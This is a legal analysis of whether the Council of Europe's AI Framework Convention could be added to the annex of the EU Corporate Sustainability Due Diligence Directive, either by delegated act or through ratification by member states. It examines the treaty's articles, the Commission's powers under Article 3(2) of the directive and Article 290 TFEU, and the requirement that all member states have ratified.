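The EU could in principle empower its member states to join the treaty next year, before it is in force, and their ratifications would then count towards the five it needs to enter into force. Article 2(1) TFEU does not require the EU to wait for a dispute over votes, and the recital describes when the Commission should make its proposal without forbidding an earlier one. But the Commission would have to explain why 27 countries should join a treaty that it had argued only the EU needed to join.

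## What an entry in the annex does, and whether the treaty fits

Even if every member state ratified the treaty, adding it to the annex would change a company's duties only if the entry added a harm that the directive does not yet cover or clarified the existing entries. Which of these the entry could do depends on how the directive defines harm to human rights.

### The definition of an adverse human rights impact

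A company's human rights duties under the directive all concern an "adverse human rights impact", whether it has happened or only might. Article 3(1)(c) of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1760 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) defines this as an impact on persons that results from the abuse of a human right. The right must be one of these:

- a listed right, with the meaning it has in the listed instruments, or
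- a right that is missing from the list but "enshrined" in a listed instrument, if three conditions hold. This is the residual clause.

Because the impact must be on persons, damage to a court system or an election counts only if it also involves an abuse of someone's rights. The AI treaty protects democracy and the rule of law as well as human rights, so part of its content falls outside the definition.

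The directive does not define "abuse". Bueno, Bernaz and colleagues (2024), in *The EU Directive on Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence (CSDDD)*, warn that the word suggests a state breaching its legal duties, and so may set the threshold for a company's due diligence too high. The European Parliament had wanted the directive to cover any action that removes or reduces people's ability to enjoy a right. Amnesty International's *Recommendations for material scope (human rights)*, written with five other organisations before the final negotiations, supported the Parliament's version. The difference could matter for AI. A news feed that makes opposing views slightly harder to find arguably reduces people's ability to form opinions, but few courts would call it an abuse.

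### Two kinds of entry

The annex ties the listed right to privacy to Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. One kind of entry would add an article of the AI treaty, such as Article 11, to a reference like this. An authority would then interpret the right to privacy in line with both articles. Companies would still have to respect the same right, but Article 11 would help determine what it covers.

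The other kind of entry would name the whole treaty as a listed instrument. That would extend the residual clause to any further human right the treaty enshrines. Freedom of expression already falls under the clause this way, as Bueno and colleagues point out. It is not among the 16 listed rights, but the Covenant, a listed instrument, protects it.

Adding an article alone would create a drafting problem. Every treaty article that now accompanies a listed right comes from a listed instrument, and the definition ties the listed rights to their meaning in those instruments. If the Commission cited Article 11 but left the treaty off the list of instruments, a company could argue that Article 11 was irrelevant. A court would probably reply that a specific reference must have some effect. Making both entries would avoid the dispute, though the Commission's power to make either is limited.

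### The conditions of the residual clause

Suppose a lender's AI system offers worse terms to members of an ethnic minority. The listed right against unequal treatment concerns only employment, so it does not help them. But Article 26 of the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects people against discrimination more generally. The lender's conduct therefore falls under the directive if it meets the three conditions of the residual clause:

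1. *A company can abuse the right.* This excludes rights that only a state can deny, such as the right to have a higher court review a conviction. The lender might argue that Article 26 belongs with these, because it mainly concerns what the law must guarantee.
2. *The abuse directly impairs a legal interest that the listed instruments protect.* A borrower who gets worse terms because of their ethnicity should be able to show this. A shopkeeper who loses trade because the borrowers have less to spend probably could not.
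3. *The company could reasonably have foreseen the risk that the right might be affected.* The test takes account of the company's business, its chain of activities, its sector and where it operates. Bias in AI systems is well documented, so a lender would struggle to claim surprise.

These conditions came from the member states' ministers in the Council of the European Union. Amnesty International and its partners wanted to delete them, arguing that companies would have to put every possible impact through three complicated tests and that victims would have more to prove in court.

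The negotiators changed only the third condition. Under the ministers' version, the company must have been able to identify the abuse, while under the final version it must have been able to foresee the risk. The change suits AI because a developer can often foresee a type of harm before there is a case to identify.

If the treaty were listed in the annex, its rights would have to meet the same conditions. But first, someone would have to identify a human right that the treaty enshrines.

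### Testing the treaty's articles

The treaty's drafters did not intend to create new human rights or human rights obligations, and the Council of Europe's explanatory report repeats this in its comments on democratic processes, the chapter of principles and non-discrimination. The report is not authoritative, though, so the treaty's articles still need checking.

Article 4 of the Council of Europe treaty, its general provision on human rights, requires each party to keep AI activities in line with the human rights obligations "enshrined in applicable international law and in its domestic law". The residual clause also depends on the word "enshrined", but Article 4 uses it for rights set out in other law.

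The explanatory report names 25 instruments in which a party might find those rights, including the three UN treaties that the annex already lists. A lawyer might argue that listing the AI treaty would bring in all the others through Article 4. Those include the UN disability convention, which the negotiators took out of the annex, and the European Convention on Human Rights, which they never put in. A court would probably reject that argument, because it would let one entry overturn many deliberate choices.

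The committee that studied the idea of a treaty in 2020 had hoped it would spell out what existing rights mean when AI is involved. Stoyanova gives the example of the right to a fair trial, which could include a right to challenge evidence obtained with the help of an AI system. Stoyanova thinks Article 4 does not spell out rights in this way.

**Article 10**, on equality, first requires measures to ensure that AI activities respect the prohibition of discrimination "as provided under applicable international and domestic law", so the prohibition again comes from other law. Its more ambitious second paragraph commits parties to adopt or maintain measures aimed at overcoming inequalities, which the explanatory report says include structural and historical ones. But these measures are for governments to take, and the commitment goes no further than each party's existing human rights obligations.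 A company can discriminate against someone, but it is hard to see how it could abuse that person's right to have a government adopt such measures.

**Article 11** requires parties to protect the "privacy rights of individuals" and their personal data. It assumes that these rights already exist, though its wording comes closer to stating a right. One source the explanatory report gives is Article 17 of the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the annex already cites for privacy.

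Stoyanova contrasts the AI treaty with Convention 108+, the Council of Europe's updated data protection treaty. Convention 108+ gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that significantly affects them and is based solely on automated processing, unless the decision-maker takes their views into account. A company could clearly abuse such a right, and the AI treaty contains nothing as specific.

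**Article 7** is a better candidate, because it does not refer to other law. Parties must adopt or maintain measures "to respect human dignity and individual autonomy". The explanatory report adds that AI should not reduce people to "mere data points", and that people should have control over how AI affects their lives. If this were a right, it would be far-reaching, and people might be able to refuse to let an algorithm assess them for a loan.

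The 2020 study recommended something close to that, and the first drafts contained specific rights to the same effect. The final article kept only the principle. The explanatory report does not mention being able to refuse, and it describes the principles in this chapter as deliberately general. A company would struggle to work out when it had abused somebody's autonomy in this sense.

**Article 12** requires each party to take measures, "as appropriate", to promote the reliability of AI systems and trust in their outputs. It mentions no right or rights holder. Reliability is important for safety, and the explanatory report mentions robustness, accuracy and cybersecurity. However, an unreliable system does not in itself abuse anyone's human rights. If faulty medical software killed a patient, the relevant right would be the right to life, which the annex already lists.

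Article 14 requires parties to provide effective remedies when AI activities violate human rights. They must also ensure that affected people can get enough information about certain systems to contest the decisions those systems make or substantially inform. But a remedy presupposes a violation of another right, and the duty applies only "to the extent remedies are required by" a party's international obligations.

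The explanatory report refers to "specific new obligations" in its comments on Articles 14 and 15, which seems to contradict its assurance that the treaty creates no new human rights obligations. The most likely explanation is that the new obligations are procedural duties of states, which help people use the rights they already have.

**Article 15** first requires effective procedural guarantees for anyone whose human rights are significantly affected by an AI system. The explanatory report gives human review of a decision as one example. The guarantees must be "in accordance with the applicable international and domestic law", so their content again comes from existing law.

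The second paragraph, on telling people that they are dealing with a machine, is the closest the treaty comes to a new right. Stoyanova records that the July 2023 draft still stated that "any person has the right to know" this, and provided for the option of a human instead where appropriate. The final text only requires a party to "seek to ensure" that people are notified, "as appropriate for the context". Because the drafters removed the words that created a right, it would be odd to conclude that the treaty enshrines one.

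### The argument that listing would be empty

The case against listing the treaty as an instrument can now be stated in four steps:

1. The directive requires a company to address a human rights impact only if it results from the abuse of a listed right or of another right that a listed instrument enshrines.
2. Listing the treaty therefore changes a company's duties only if the treaty enshrines a human right that the annex does not already cover.
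3. The treaty enshrines no such right. It tells states to protect rights found in other law, and a reference to those rights does not enshrine them.
4. Listing the treaty would therefore change nothing for companies.

The first step only restates the definition. The third is also sound for most of the treaty, though someone could argue that Article 7 or Article 15(2) is an exception. The second step is weak because an entry might change how authorities understand the rights already in the annex, and companies might then have more to do even though the list of rights had not grown.

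The treaty does include some requirements that existing law may lack. Bär & Karrer's *No Swiss AI Act* (2025), a note by a Swiss law firm, predicts that Switzerland will need new rules on transparency and on assessing the risks of AI systems. According to the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Regulation of AI*, the government is preparing a bill to implement the treaty and planned to submit it for consultation by the end of 2026. That bill can set out what a company has to do, but an entry in the annex would consist of little more than the treaty's name.

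### What listing could still achieve

Supporters of listing can point out that the International Labour Organization's conventions also bind only states. Convention No 111, for instance, requires each state to pursue a national policy of equality in employment, yet the EU used it in the annex to help define a prohibition for companies. So the AI treaty's focus on states can't disqualify it from being listed.

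The comparison is less helpful on content. Convention No 111 also defines discrimination, as a distinction, exclusion or preference on certain grounds that impairs equality of opportunity at work. An authority can compare an employer's conduct with that definition. The EU's legislators then wrote their own prohibition in point 14 of the list of rights and cited the convention beside it, whereas merely listing the AI treaty would not add such a prohibition.

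The annex already lists Convention No 105 on the abolition of forced labour without citing it beside any right. A company can still tell what that convention forbids, such as forced labour as a punishment for striking.

The treaty could guide how authorities interpret rights already in the directive's annex. Stoyanova argues that the treaty's principles can do this for human rights law in general, where standards for AI are still developing. An authority deciding whether an AI system interferes with privacy must currently work from a 1966 covenant that doesn't mention training data or automated profiling.

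Amnesty International and its partners made a similar argument for listing the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples. They accepted that the declaration contained no additional rights, but thought listing it would show companies that know little about human rights law how existing rights apply to Indigenous peoples. The negotiators did not list it. Unlike the declaration, the AI treaty is binding, but it is much less detailed. Stoyanova finds that its provisions on discrimination "do not add further specificities". Most of the practical guidance is in the explanatory report, which an authority could give less weight.

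Companies might also object that Article 21 rules out this use of the treaty. Under that article, nothing in the treaty may be construed as "limiting, derogating from or otherwise affecting" existing human rights, and if Article 11 gave privacy a wider meaning, it would arguably affect that right. This objection is weak, because Article 21 is titled "Safeguard for existing human rights" and the explanatory report connects it with the highest possible level of protection. Also, the right in question would be the one in the annex, which is part of EU law, and the EU is free to give it a wider meaning than the Covenant does.

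If guidance is the main benefit, citing particular articles makes more sense than listing the whole treaty. The annex could cite Article 11 alongside the right to privacy, and Article 10 alongside the prohibition of unequal treatment in employment. Companies would then know which right each article is meant to clarify.

### A hiring system with and without the entry

Suppose a large retailer uses an AI system to rank job applicants. The system learned from the retailer's past hiring decisions, which favoured men, and it ranks women below equally qualified men.

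The directive covers this without a new entry, even though a machine did the ranking. Point 14 of its annex prohibits unequal treatment in employment, including on grounds of sex, unless the requirements of the job justify it. Convention No 111, which point 14 cites, treats access to a job as part of employment, so the point protects applicants as well as staff. The retailer would have to look for such bias, correct the system or stop using it, and provide a remedy to the women it had wrongly turned down.

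If point 14 also cited Article 10 of the treaty, the prohibition would be the same, but the retailer might find it harder to defend a superficial check. The Council of Europe's explanatory report names recruitment as a use of AI that can affect human rights, and it describes several sources of bias, such as developers' prejudices, unrepresentative training data, and staff trusting a system's results over their own judgement. An authority could use this list to argue that the retailer should have examined the training data. It could probably make that argument today, since nothing in the directive prevents it from consulting the report, but the argument would be stronger with the entry.

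The entry could make more difference if the system marked down applicants with disabilities. Point 14 does not name disability, but it introduces its examples with "in particular", so it could cover other grounds. The explanatory report lists the UN disability convention as a source of the equality that Article 10 protects, and an authority could rely on this to read disability into point 14. EU law already prohibits employers in the EU from discriminating against disabled people, so the entry would mostly benefit people who work for subsidiaries and suppliers in countries with weaker laws.

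Now suppose the system treats all applicants equally but interviews them through a chatbot that poses as a human recruiter. No listed right clearly covers this deception. Listing the whole treaty would let an applicant cite Article 15(2), but the residual clause applies only to human rights. Article 15(2) contains only a government's duty to seek to ensure that people are told they are interacting with an AI system. The retailer could reply that it had not abused any right the treaty enshrines, and it would probably win.

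## The Commission's power to amend the annex

To add Article 11 of the AI treaty to the listed right to privacy, or to name the whole treaty as a listed instrument, someone has to amend the annex. Article 3(2) of the European Union's due diligence directive lets the Commission do this by delegated act, but only in three ways:

- **Point (a)** lets it add references to *articles* of treaties that fall within the scope of a specific right, prohibition or obligation already in the annex.
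- **Point (b)** lets it update the annex's references when states modify, supersede or abrogate the treaties concerned.
- **Point (c)** lets it replace a listed instrument with a new one "covering the same subject matter", or add the new one alongside. It must do so in line with developments in "the relevant international fora" concerning the listed instruments.

Points (a) and (c) also require that all member states have ratified the treaty. Even if they had, the treaty would still have to fit one of the three points.

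### Where the power came from

The Commission did not ask for this power in its proposal of February 2022, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)71* (2022). The proposal allowed delegated acts only on what companies must report. It left the annex to a general review seven years after the law took effect, when the Commission would consider whether international developments made changes necessary.

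In November 2022 the member states' ambassadors sent ministers a draft, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), which narrowed the annex to treaties that every member state had ratified. They gave legitimacy as the reason, because these treaties legally bind only states. They also wanted the annex to refer only to obligations that companies, not just states, can observe. The draft's recital on delegated acts still dealt only with reporting.

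The same was true of all three institutions' texts when negotiations began in June 2023, according to the Council of the European Union's comparison table, *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). The negotiators held five political meetings between June and December 2023, followed by nine technical ones. The resulting draft of 24 January 2024 includes the power to amend the annex. *Synopse zur Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive (CS3D)* (Rothenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) compares that draft with the original proposal and marks the power as new. The wording of the power is almost the same in the current law.

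The power seems to have been a compromise over labour treaties. The European Trade Union Confederation's assessment of the deal (ETUC, 2024) records that the governments struck several UN, labour and Council of Europe instruments from the list, and that the Parliament failed to get an open-ended clause for rights the annex does not mention. But the deal allowed the list to be extended later. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a note to the ambassadors, explained that core conventions of the International Labour Organization (ILO) would enter the annex by delegated act once all member states had ratified them.

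ETUC identifies these as ILO Conventions 155 and 187, on health and safety at work, and connects them with a recital in the draft. The ILO declared both conventions fundamental in June 2022, four months after the Commission proposed the directive. The negotiators therefore had two particular treaties in mind and wanted to be able to add them without renegotiating the whole directive. The AI treaty was not yet final, and none of the explanations of the power concerns technology.

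ETUC already expected the ratification condition to cause problems. Many governments had not ratified the two conventions, and ETUC said their "excuse" was that EU law on workplace safety was more comprehensive. The EU has a similar reason for keeping its member states out of the AI treaty.

The 2026 revision of the directive rewrote two definitions in Article 3 but did not change this power. As of March 2026, the Commission had never used it.

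### A sample amendment under point (a)

The annex's entry on privacy prohibits arbitrary or unlawful interference with a person's privacy, and takes its meaning from Article 17 of the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. A delegated act to add the AI treaty might read:

> In Part I, Section 1, of the Annex, in the entry on privacy, after "Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights", insert "and, as regards artificial intelligence systems, Article 11 of the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence of 5 September 2024".

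This fits point (a) quite well. It adds a reference only to Article 11, which is about privacy, rather than to the whole treaty, and it attaches that article to a specific listed right. The directive does not require the treaty to come from a particular organisation or to be about human rights in general.

Article 11 requires parties to protect personal data as well as privacy, and EU law treats data protection as a separate right, with its own article in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. A company could therefore object that part of Article 11 lies outside the listed right, if that right covers only privacy. But the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, has read Article 17 since 1988 as requiring states to regulate how public and private bodies collect and hold personal information on computers, so data protection is at least partly within the listed right. A cautious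 drafter could add the words "in so far as it concerns privacy", though this would invite argument about where privacy ends.

It would matter little under point (a) if a company also objected that Article 11 is addressed to governments, because the annex already contains a prohibition that companies can observe, and Article 11 would only help to interpret it.

A harder problem is that a company could call Article 11 irrelevant as long as its treaty is not on the list of instruments, and point (a) does not let the Commission add to that list. However, point (a) refers to articles of "international instruments ratified by all Member States", without requiring that those instruments be listed. The legislators presumably expected a reference to an unlisted treaty to have some effect, or they would have limited point (a) to listed instruments. A company could answer that point (a) would still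 be useful under its reading, because the Commission could add references to further articles of treaties already listed. The broader reading seems better because it gives the words their ordinary meaning.

Point (a) would let in little else from the treaty:

- Article 10 could accompany the ban on unequal treatment in employment, but the reference would have to be limited to employment, because the article covers discrimination of every kind.
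- Article 7, on dignity and autonomy, has no obvious listed right to accompany. Nor does Article 5, which among other things protects people's ability to form opinions freely. The annex lists freedom of thought, conscience and religion, but the Covenant deals with opinions in a separate article that the annex does not cite.
- Article 12, on reliability, and Article 16, under which parties must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks of AI systems, concern every right at once. Point (a) requires a *specific* one.

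Article 16 is the most unfortunate omission, because it is the part of the treaty that most resembles due diligence. Linking it to the right to life, on the basis that a dangerous system may kill people, would bring almost any safety rule within the scope of that right and leave the word "specific" with very little effect.

### Why point (b) does not help

The AI treaty does not qualify under point (b), the only one of the three points without a ratification condition.

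Point (b) exists to keep the annex up to date. For instance, the states that belong to the convention on persistent chemicals regularly amend it to cover more substances, and the annex may need to change accordingly. Point (b) applies only if something has happened to a treaty that the annex already mentions.

The AI treaty has not changed any of the treaties already in the annex. Under the general law of treaties, a later treaty replaces an earlier one if all the parties to the earlier treaty join the new one, and they either intend to replace it or cannot apply both. The Covenant on Civil and Political Rights has more than 170 parties, most of which are not involved in the AI treaty. The Covenant also has its own amendment procedure through the United Nations.

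Article 21 of the AI treaty also confirms that its drafters did not intend to replace anything. The treaty guides how the Covenant is applied when AI is involved, which could loosely be called "modifying" how it works, but it leaves the Covenant's rules in place. Article 17 of the Covenant reads exactly as it did in 1966, so the Commission has no reference to update.

### Whether the treaty covers "the same subject matter"

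The Commission could add the whole treaty to the list of instruments only under point (c). Point (c) matters most for the residual clause. The relevant option is to add the AI treaty alongside the Covenant, since nobody would suggest replacing the Covenant with it.

The case for adding the AI treaty begins with the ILO's health and safety conventions. Convention 155 is a specialised treaty on dangers at work. No ILO convention in the annex covers that subject, but the Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which is listed, mentions safe and healthy working conditions in half a line. If the negotiators meant point (c) for Convention 155, a specialised treaty can share its subject matter with a general covenant that mentions the subject only briefly. The AI treaty could then share its subject matter with the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, since both cover privacy and discrimination.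 The annex also already mixes general and specialised treaties. For example, the Convention on the Rights of the Child repeats many of the Covenants' rights for children.

This argument is reasonable, but the comparison is flawed because safety at work is a subject in one of the listed covenants, while AI is not a subject in any of them. The AI treaty covers how all human rights, along with democracy and the rule of law, apply to one technology. A treaty on medicine or policing could do the same for its field, and few people would say that it had the same subject matter as the Covenant. The negotiators may also have expected the health and safety conventions to be added under point (a), in connection with the listed right to fair working conditions. If so, those conventions don't help interpret point (c).

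The wording of point (c) also favours a narrow reading. It uses the phrase "the same subject matter" twice, once for replacing a listed instrument and once for adding to the list. The phrase must be read strictly for replacements, because otherwise the Commission could swap a convention on child labour for one on some other part of labour law and leave a gap. It should normally have the same meaning for additions.

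A broad reading would also let the Commission reverse a deliberate choice of the legislators by an act they never voted for. If every treaty about human rights shared its subject matter with the Covenants, the Commission could restore the UN conventions on racial discrimination, on discrimination against women and on disability. All member states have ratified these three conventions, and ETUC lists them among the instruments that the governments removed.

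Supporters of the AI treaty can answer that point (c) admits only *new* instruments. The conventions on race, women and disability date from 1965, 1979 and 2006, well before the directive. The AI treaty dates from 2024 and is new on any definition. This reply weakens the objection. But Convention 155 dates from 1981, so anyone who relies on it to show that "subject matter" is broad can't also insist that "new" means recent.

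On balance, the narrow reading is more convincing, and the AI treaty does not qualify under it. A court could disagree, since the directive does not define the phrase and no court has ruled on it.

### Whether the Council of Europe is a "relevant" forum

The Council of Europe is an international forum that has written human rights treaties for more than 70 years. ETUC lists its convention on violence against women among the instruments that the governments deleted, which is some sign that the EU institutions had regarded such treaties as suitable for the annex. The deletion shows little about the forum, because several member states have not ratified that convention and it would have failed the governments' own test.

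However, the developments must concern "the instruments listed", all of which come from the United Nations or the ILO. If the ILO declares more of its conventions fundamental, that plainly concerns the ILO conventions in the annex, whereas a new Council of Europe treaty does not affect the listed instruments. The AI treaty's explanatory report mentions the UN covenants, but that is a weak basis for calling the treaty a development concerning them.

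This could change if the UN Human Rights Committee adopted guidance on AI and recommended the Council of Europe's treaty as a means of carrying out the Covenant. The Commission could then point to a development in the right forum concerning the Covenant, which the annex already lists. It would still have to show that the two treaties cover the same subject matter.

### The limits in Article 290

Besides the directive, Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) limits the Commission. It allows a law to delegate power to the Commission only over "non-essential elements". The law must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the power, and the legislators must decide the essential elements themselves.

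The EU's Court of Justice explained what counts as essential in *Parliament v Council* (Case C-355/10), decided in 2012. An EU law on border checks allowed additional measures on surveillance, and the Council of the European Union used an older procedure similar to delegation to adopt rules for patrols at sea. These let border guards stop and seize ships, detain the people on board and take them to another country. The Court annulled the rules. It held that an element is essential if it requires political choices that weigh conflicting interests, and that powers which interfere seriously with people's fundamental rights also need the legislators' involvement. Courts decide on objective grounds whether an element is essential, so the legislators cannot settle the question by labelling something a detail.

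In *Parliament v Commission* (Case C-286/14), decided in 2016, the Court annulled a Commission act because of its form rather than its content. A law on funding for transport, energy and telecommunications networks had empowered the Commission to adopt acts "detailing" the funding priorities, and the Commission did so by inserting a new part into the law's annex. The Court held that the Commission had the power only to supplement the law by adding detail in a separate act, not to amend it by changing its text.

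The sample amendment would pass this second test because it adds a reference to the annex, which Article 3(2) expressly empowers the Commission to do. But the Commission could not write into the privacy entry that companies must, for example, check whether their training data contains personal information. That would be a new rule, and Article 3(2) provides only for references. The Commission could put such advice in its guidelines, which do not bind companies.

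The test from the border case is harder to apply. A reference to Article 11 would probably count as non-essential, since privacy is already in the annex and the reference would only help to interpret it. Listing the whole treaty is more doubtful, because someone would have to decide whether a general law on due diligence should also be a law on AI, and weigh the interests of users, developers and governments. The legislators recently touched on that question in recital 36 of the 2026 amendments, where they denied any aim of providing a comprehensive framework for human rights in companies' operations.

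Supporters could reply that listing the treaty would create few new duties, because the treaty contains hardly any new rights. This is probably true, and the less the entry would do, the easier it is to defend as non-essential. But if supporters claimed that listing would force developers to manage the gravest risks of AI, they would give their opponents the best argument for annulment.

The Commission fared better in a more recent case. In 2022 it used a delegated act to include some nuclear and gas projects in the EU's classification of sustainable investments. Austria sued, and in September 2025 the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, dismissed the case (T-625/22), holding that the Commission had stayed within its powers. Nuclear energy is one of the most divisive issues in European politics, so the ruling suggests that controversy alone does not make a decision essential.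 However, the legislators had asked the Commission to work out technical criteria for sustainable investments, which required much more judgement than Article 3(2) of the due diligence directive leaves to it.

The courts hold the Commission to the conditions set in the parent law. In 2018 the General Court annulled energy labelling rules for vacuum cleaners after the manufacturer Dyson challenged them. The parent law required labels to reflect energy use while the appliance was running, but the Commission had based them on tests with an empty dust container. A delegated act that stretched "the same subject matter" to include AI could face a similar challenge.

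### How Parliament and the Council can stop a delegated act

Under Article 34 of the directive, the Commission must consult experts chosen by each member state before it adopts a delegated act. ETUC wondered whether this excluded everyone else, such as trade unions. The text does not forbid the Commission from consulting others, but it does not require it to.

After adopting the act, the Commission notifies the Parliament and the Council of the European Union at the same time. Each then has two months to object, and either can extend the period by another two. The act does not enter into force if either objects, but it can enter into force before the period ends if both tell the Commission that they will not object.

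This favours the Commission, because nobody has to vote for the act. Under Article 290 TFEU, the Parliament can object only by a majority of all its members, or 361 of 720 votes, however many turn up. In the Council, at least 20 of the 27 governments must object, and they must represent at least 65% of the EU's population. The investment rules that Austria challenged also passed this stage. In July 2022, 278 members of the Parliament voted to object to them, but 353 votes were needed.

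A proposal to list the AI treaty might therefore pass even if most governments were unenthusiastic. But the Commission would first have to want the treaty listed, and it has spent the past two years cutting the directive back.

The Commission holds the power for an indefinite period from 25 July 2024, but the Parliament or the Council can also revoke it at any time, by the same majorities. Revocation does not affect acts already in force, so it could not remove an entry that had taken effect. It would also stop the Commission from adding the health and safety conventions for which the negotiators apparently created the power, so opponents of an AI entry would have good reason to prefer objecting to that entry alone.

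After that, opponents would have to go to court. A member state, the Parliament or the Council can ask the Court of Justice to annul a delegated act within two months of its publication, without showing that the act affects them. A company would find this harder, because the directive binds member states and a new entry would reach companies only through national law. A developer would probably have to wait until a national authority acted against it, then argue before a national court that the entry was invalid. That court would have to refer the question to the Court of Justice before it could set the entry aside. The Court of Justice could therefore declare an entry invalid years later, when an authority first enforced it, even if nobody had challenged it at the start.

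## The requirement that all member states have ratified

The EU due diligence directive lets the Commission add only treaties "ratified by all Member States". This applies whether the Commission uses point (a) to cite Article 11 of the AI treaty or tries to use point (c) to list the whole treaty. None of the 27 member states has ratified the treaty. The EU itself ratified it in May 2026, and the Council of the European Union holds that only the EU should be a party.

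The directive does not specify whether the EU's own ratification counts. Read literally, the requirement is that each member state ratify for itself, but on a functional reading the EU's ratification would be enough, because EU law binds member states to treaties that the EU concludes. The Commission has never used its power to amend the annex, so no court has had to decide which reading is correct.

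### The literal reading

The literal reading has four steps:

1. The Commission may add a treaty, or an article of one, only if all member states have ratified the treaty.
2. A state ratifies a treaty by consenting to it in its own name.
3. The EU is a separate legal person, and it ratified the AI treaty only for itself.
4. No member state has therefore ratified the treaty, and the Commission may not add it.

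The second step uses "ratified" in its usual sense. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets out the general rules on treaties between states, defines ratification as an act by which a state establishes its consent to be bound.

Taken strictly, though, that definition is too narrow for the directive. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention Concerning Occupational Safety and Health and the Working Environment*, which lists the parties to ILO Convention 155, shows that Croatia, the Czech Republic, Slovakia and Slovenia never ratified the convention in the ordinary way. They took it over from Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia when those countries broke up. That cannot reasonably keep Convention 155 out of the annex forever, so "ratified" must cover any way in which a state becomes a party in its own right. The AI treaty still fails the requirement under this broader definition, because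 no member state is a party to it.

The third step is hard to dispute. The ministers approved the treaty "on behalf of the European Union", and the EU's ratification counts as only one of the five the treaty needs to enter into force. If it had counted as ratification by all 27 member states, which also belong to the Council of Europe, the treaty would have had far more than it needed. The ministers' fallback plan to let the member states join "alongside the Union" would also be pointless if those states had already ratified the treaty.

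The condition also has a sensible purpose. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Directive on Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence* (2022) records that the governments asked for it on grounds of legitimacy. If Poland had declined to join a treaty, it would be awkward for a Polish authority to fine a Polish company for failing to meet its standards.

When each state ratifies a treaty itself, its parliament usually has a say too. No national parliament in the EU has voted on whether to ratify the AI treaty, and a government that opposed it could have been outvoted, with its country still bound.

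It makes sense to protect individual states more carefully when the Commission acts alone, because a delegated act can take effect without a vote. National consent can matter less when ministers do vote. Germany abstained when they adopted the due diligence directive in May 2024, and German companies will have to comply with it anyway.

A better objection is that the literal reading has a perverse result. Member states are not allowed to ratify the AI treaty because EU law already covers most of its subject matter. So the more completely the EU regulates a field, the harder it becomes for the Commission to add a treaty on it to the annex. The Commission could add a treaty that 27 parliaments had approved separately, but not one with the same content that applied throughout the EU without those approvals.

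This is a strange way to choose treaties, but the condition can still be met. The EU can authorise its member states to join the AI treaty, and if all 27 did, they would satisfy the condition on either reading. The Parliament and the ministers can also change the annex themselves, and a court would more readily accept an odd result that the legislators can correct.

### The functional reading

The functional reading interprets the condition by its purpose. If that purpose is to avoid holding companies to standards that their own states have not accepted, the condition is met when every member state must respect the treaty. Article 216(2) TFEU makes agreements concluded by the EU "binding upon the institutions of the Union and on its Member States". The EU concluded the whole of the AI treaty, so on this reading its ratification satisfies the condition without separate ratification by the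 27 member states.

The obligation under Article 216(2) is enforceable. In 2004 the Court of Justice ruled that France had failed to comply with a protocol against marine pollution by letting a power station discharge fresh water and silt into the Étang de Berre, a lagoon on the Mediterranean coast. France was itself a party to the protocol, but the Commission could take it to the EU's own court because the EU had joined too. Treaties that the EU has concluded also take precedence over its directives. In this respect the AI treaty will have a firmer place in EU law than the ILO conventions, which the EU is not a party to.

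Supporters of this reading can also explain the wording. The negotiators were thinking about ILO conventions, which only states can ratify, so there was no other way to express the condition. The negotiators may not have considered a treaty that the EU would join alone.

This may well be true, but the compromise text in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Directive on Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence* (2024) counts against it. One recital refers to climate agreements "to which the Union and the Member States are parties", so the drafters knew how to mention the EU's participation when they thought it relevant. In Article 3(2), they could have written "binding on all Member States" or added a few words about ratification by the EU.

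The functional reading would also be hard for the Court of Justice to adopt. The Court often gives great weight to the purpose and context of EU law, but in 2005, in a tax dispute between the European Central Bank and Germany, it held that interpreting a provision this way cannot deprive clear and precise wording of all effect. "Ratified by all Member States" is fairly clear and precise, and reading it to include treaties that no member state had ratified would seem to leave the word "ratified" with no effect.

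Another objection, that the member states owe this obligation only to the EU, seems weaker. If Poland ignored the AI treaty, Norway would have to complain to the EU. That is important to governments, but it has little to do with whether a Polish company can fairly be held to the treaty's standards, since Poland would have to respect them either way.

Even if the functional reading were correct, the Commission would probably have to wait for the AI treaty to enter into force before adding it to the annex. The Court of Justice held in *Haegeman* (1974) that an agreement concluded by the EU forms part of EU law from the time it enters into force, and the AI treaty still needs three more ratifications to do so. Until then, the EU has consented to the treaty, but Article 216(2) does not give the member states a treaty obligation to carry out.

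The literal reading is the more lenient one here because it requires only ratification. France ratified ILO Convention 155 on 16 February 2026, and the convention takes effect for France a year later. Under the literal reading, France could already count toward the directive's requirement in 2026.

The literal reading is stronger. The functional reading has a good argument from purpose, perhaps the better one, but it requires reading "ratified" as "bound", and the legislators could have written "bound". Relying on it would also be a considerable risk for the Commission, since courts have annulled delegated acts that departed from the conditions in the parent law.

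### How other treaties would fare

The table compares the two readings on the AI treaty and five other treaties, which helps to show what each reading would commit the Commission to.

| Treaty | Has the EU joined? | Member states that have ratified | Literal reading | Functional reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILO Convention 155 | No, only states can | 20 | Fails | Fails |
| ILO Convention 187 | No, only states can | 18 | Fails | Fails |
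| UN disability convention | Yes | 27 | Passes | Passes |
| Istanbul Convention | Yes, for some parts | 22 in 2024 | Fails | Passes for those parts |
| Marrakesh Treaty | Yes, alone | None | Fails | Passes |
| AI treaty | Yes, alone, but not yet in force | None | Fails | Passes once in force |

The negotiators apparently created the power with ILO Conventions 155 and 187, on health and safety at work, in mind. Recital 32 of the text that the Council of the European Union published for adoption names both and provides for adding them "once ratified by all Member States".

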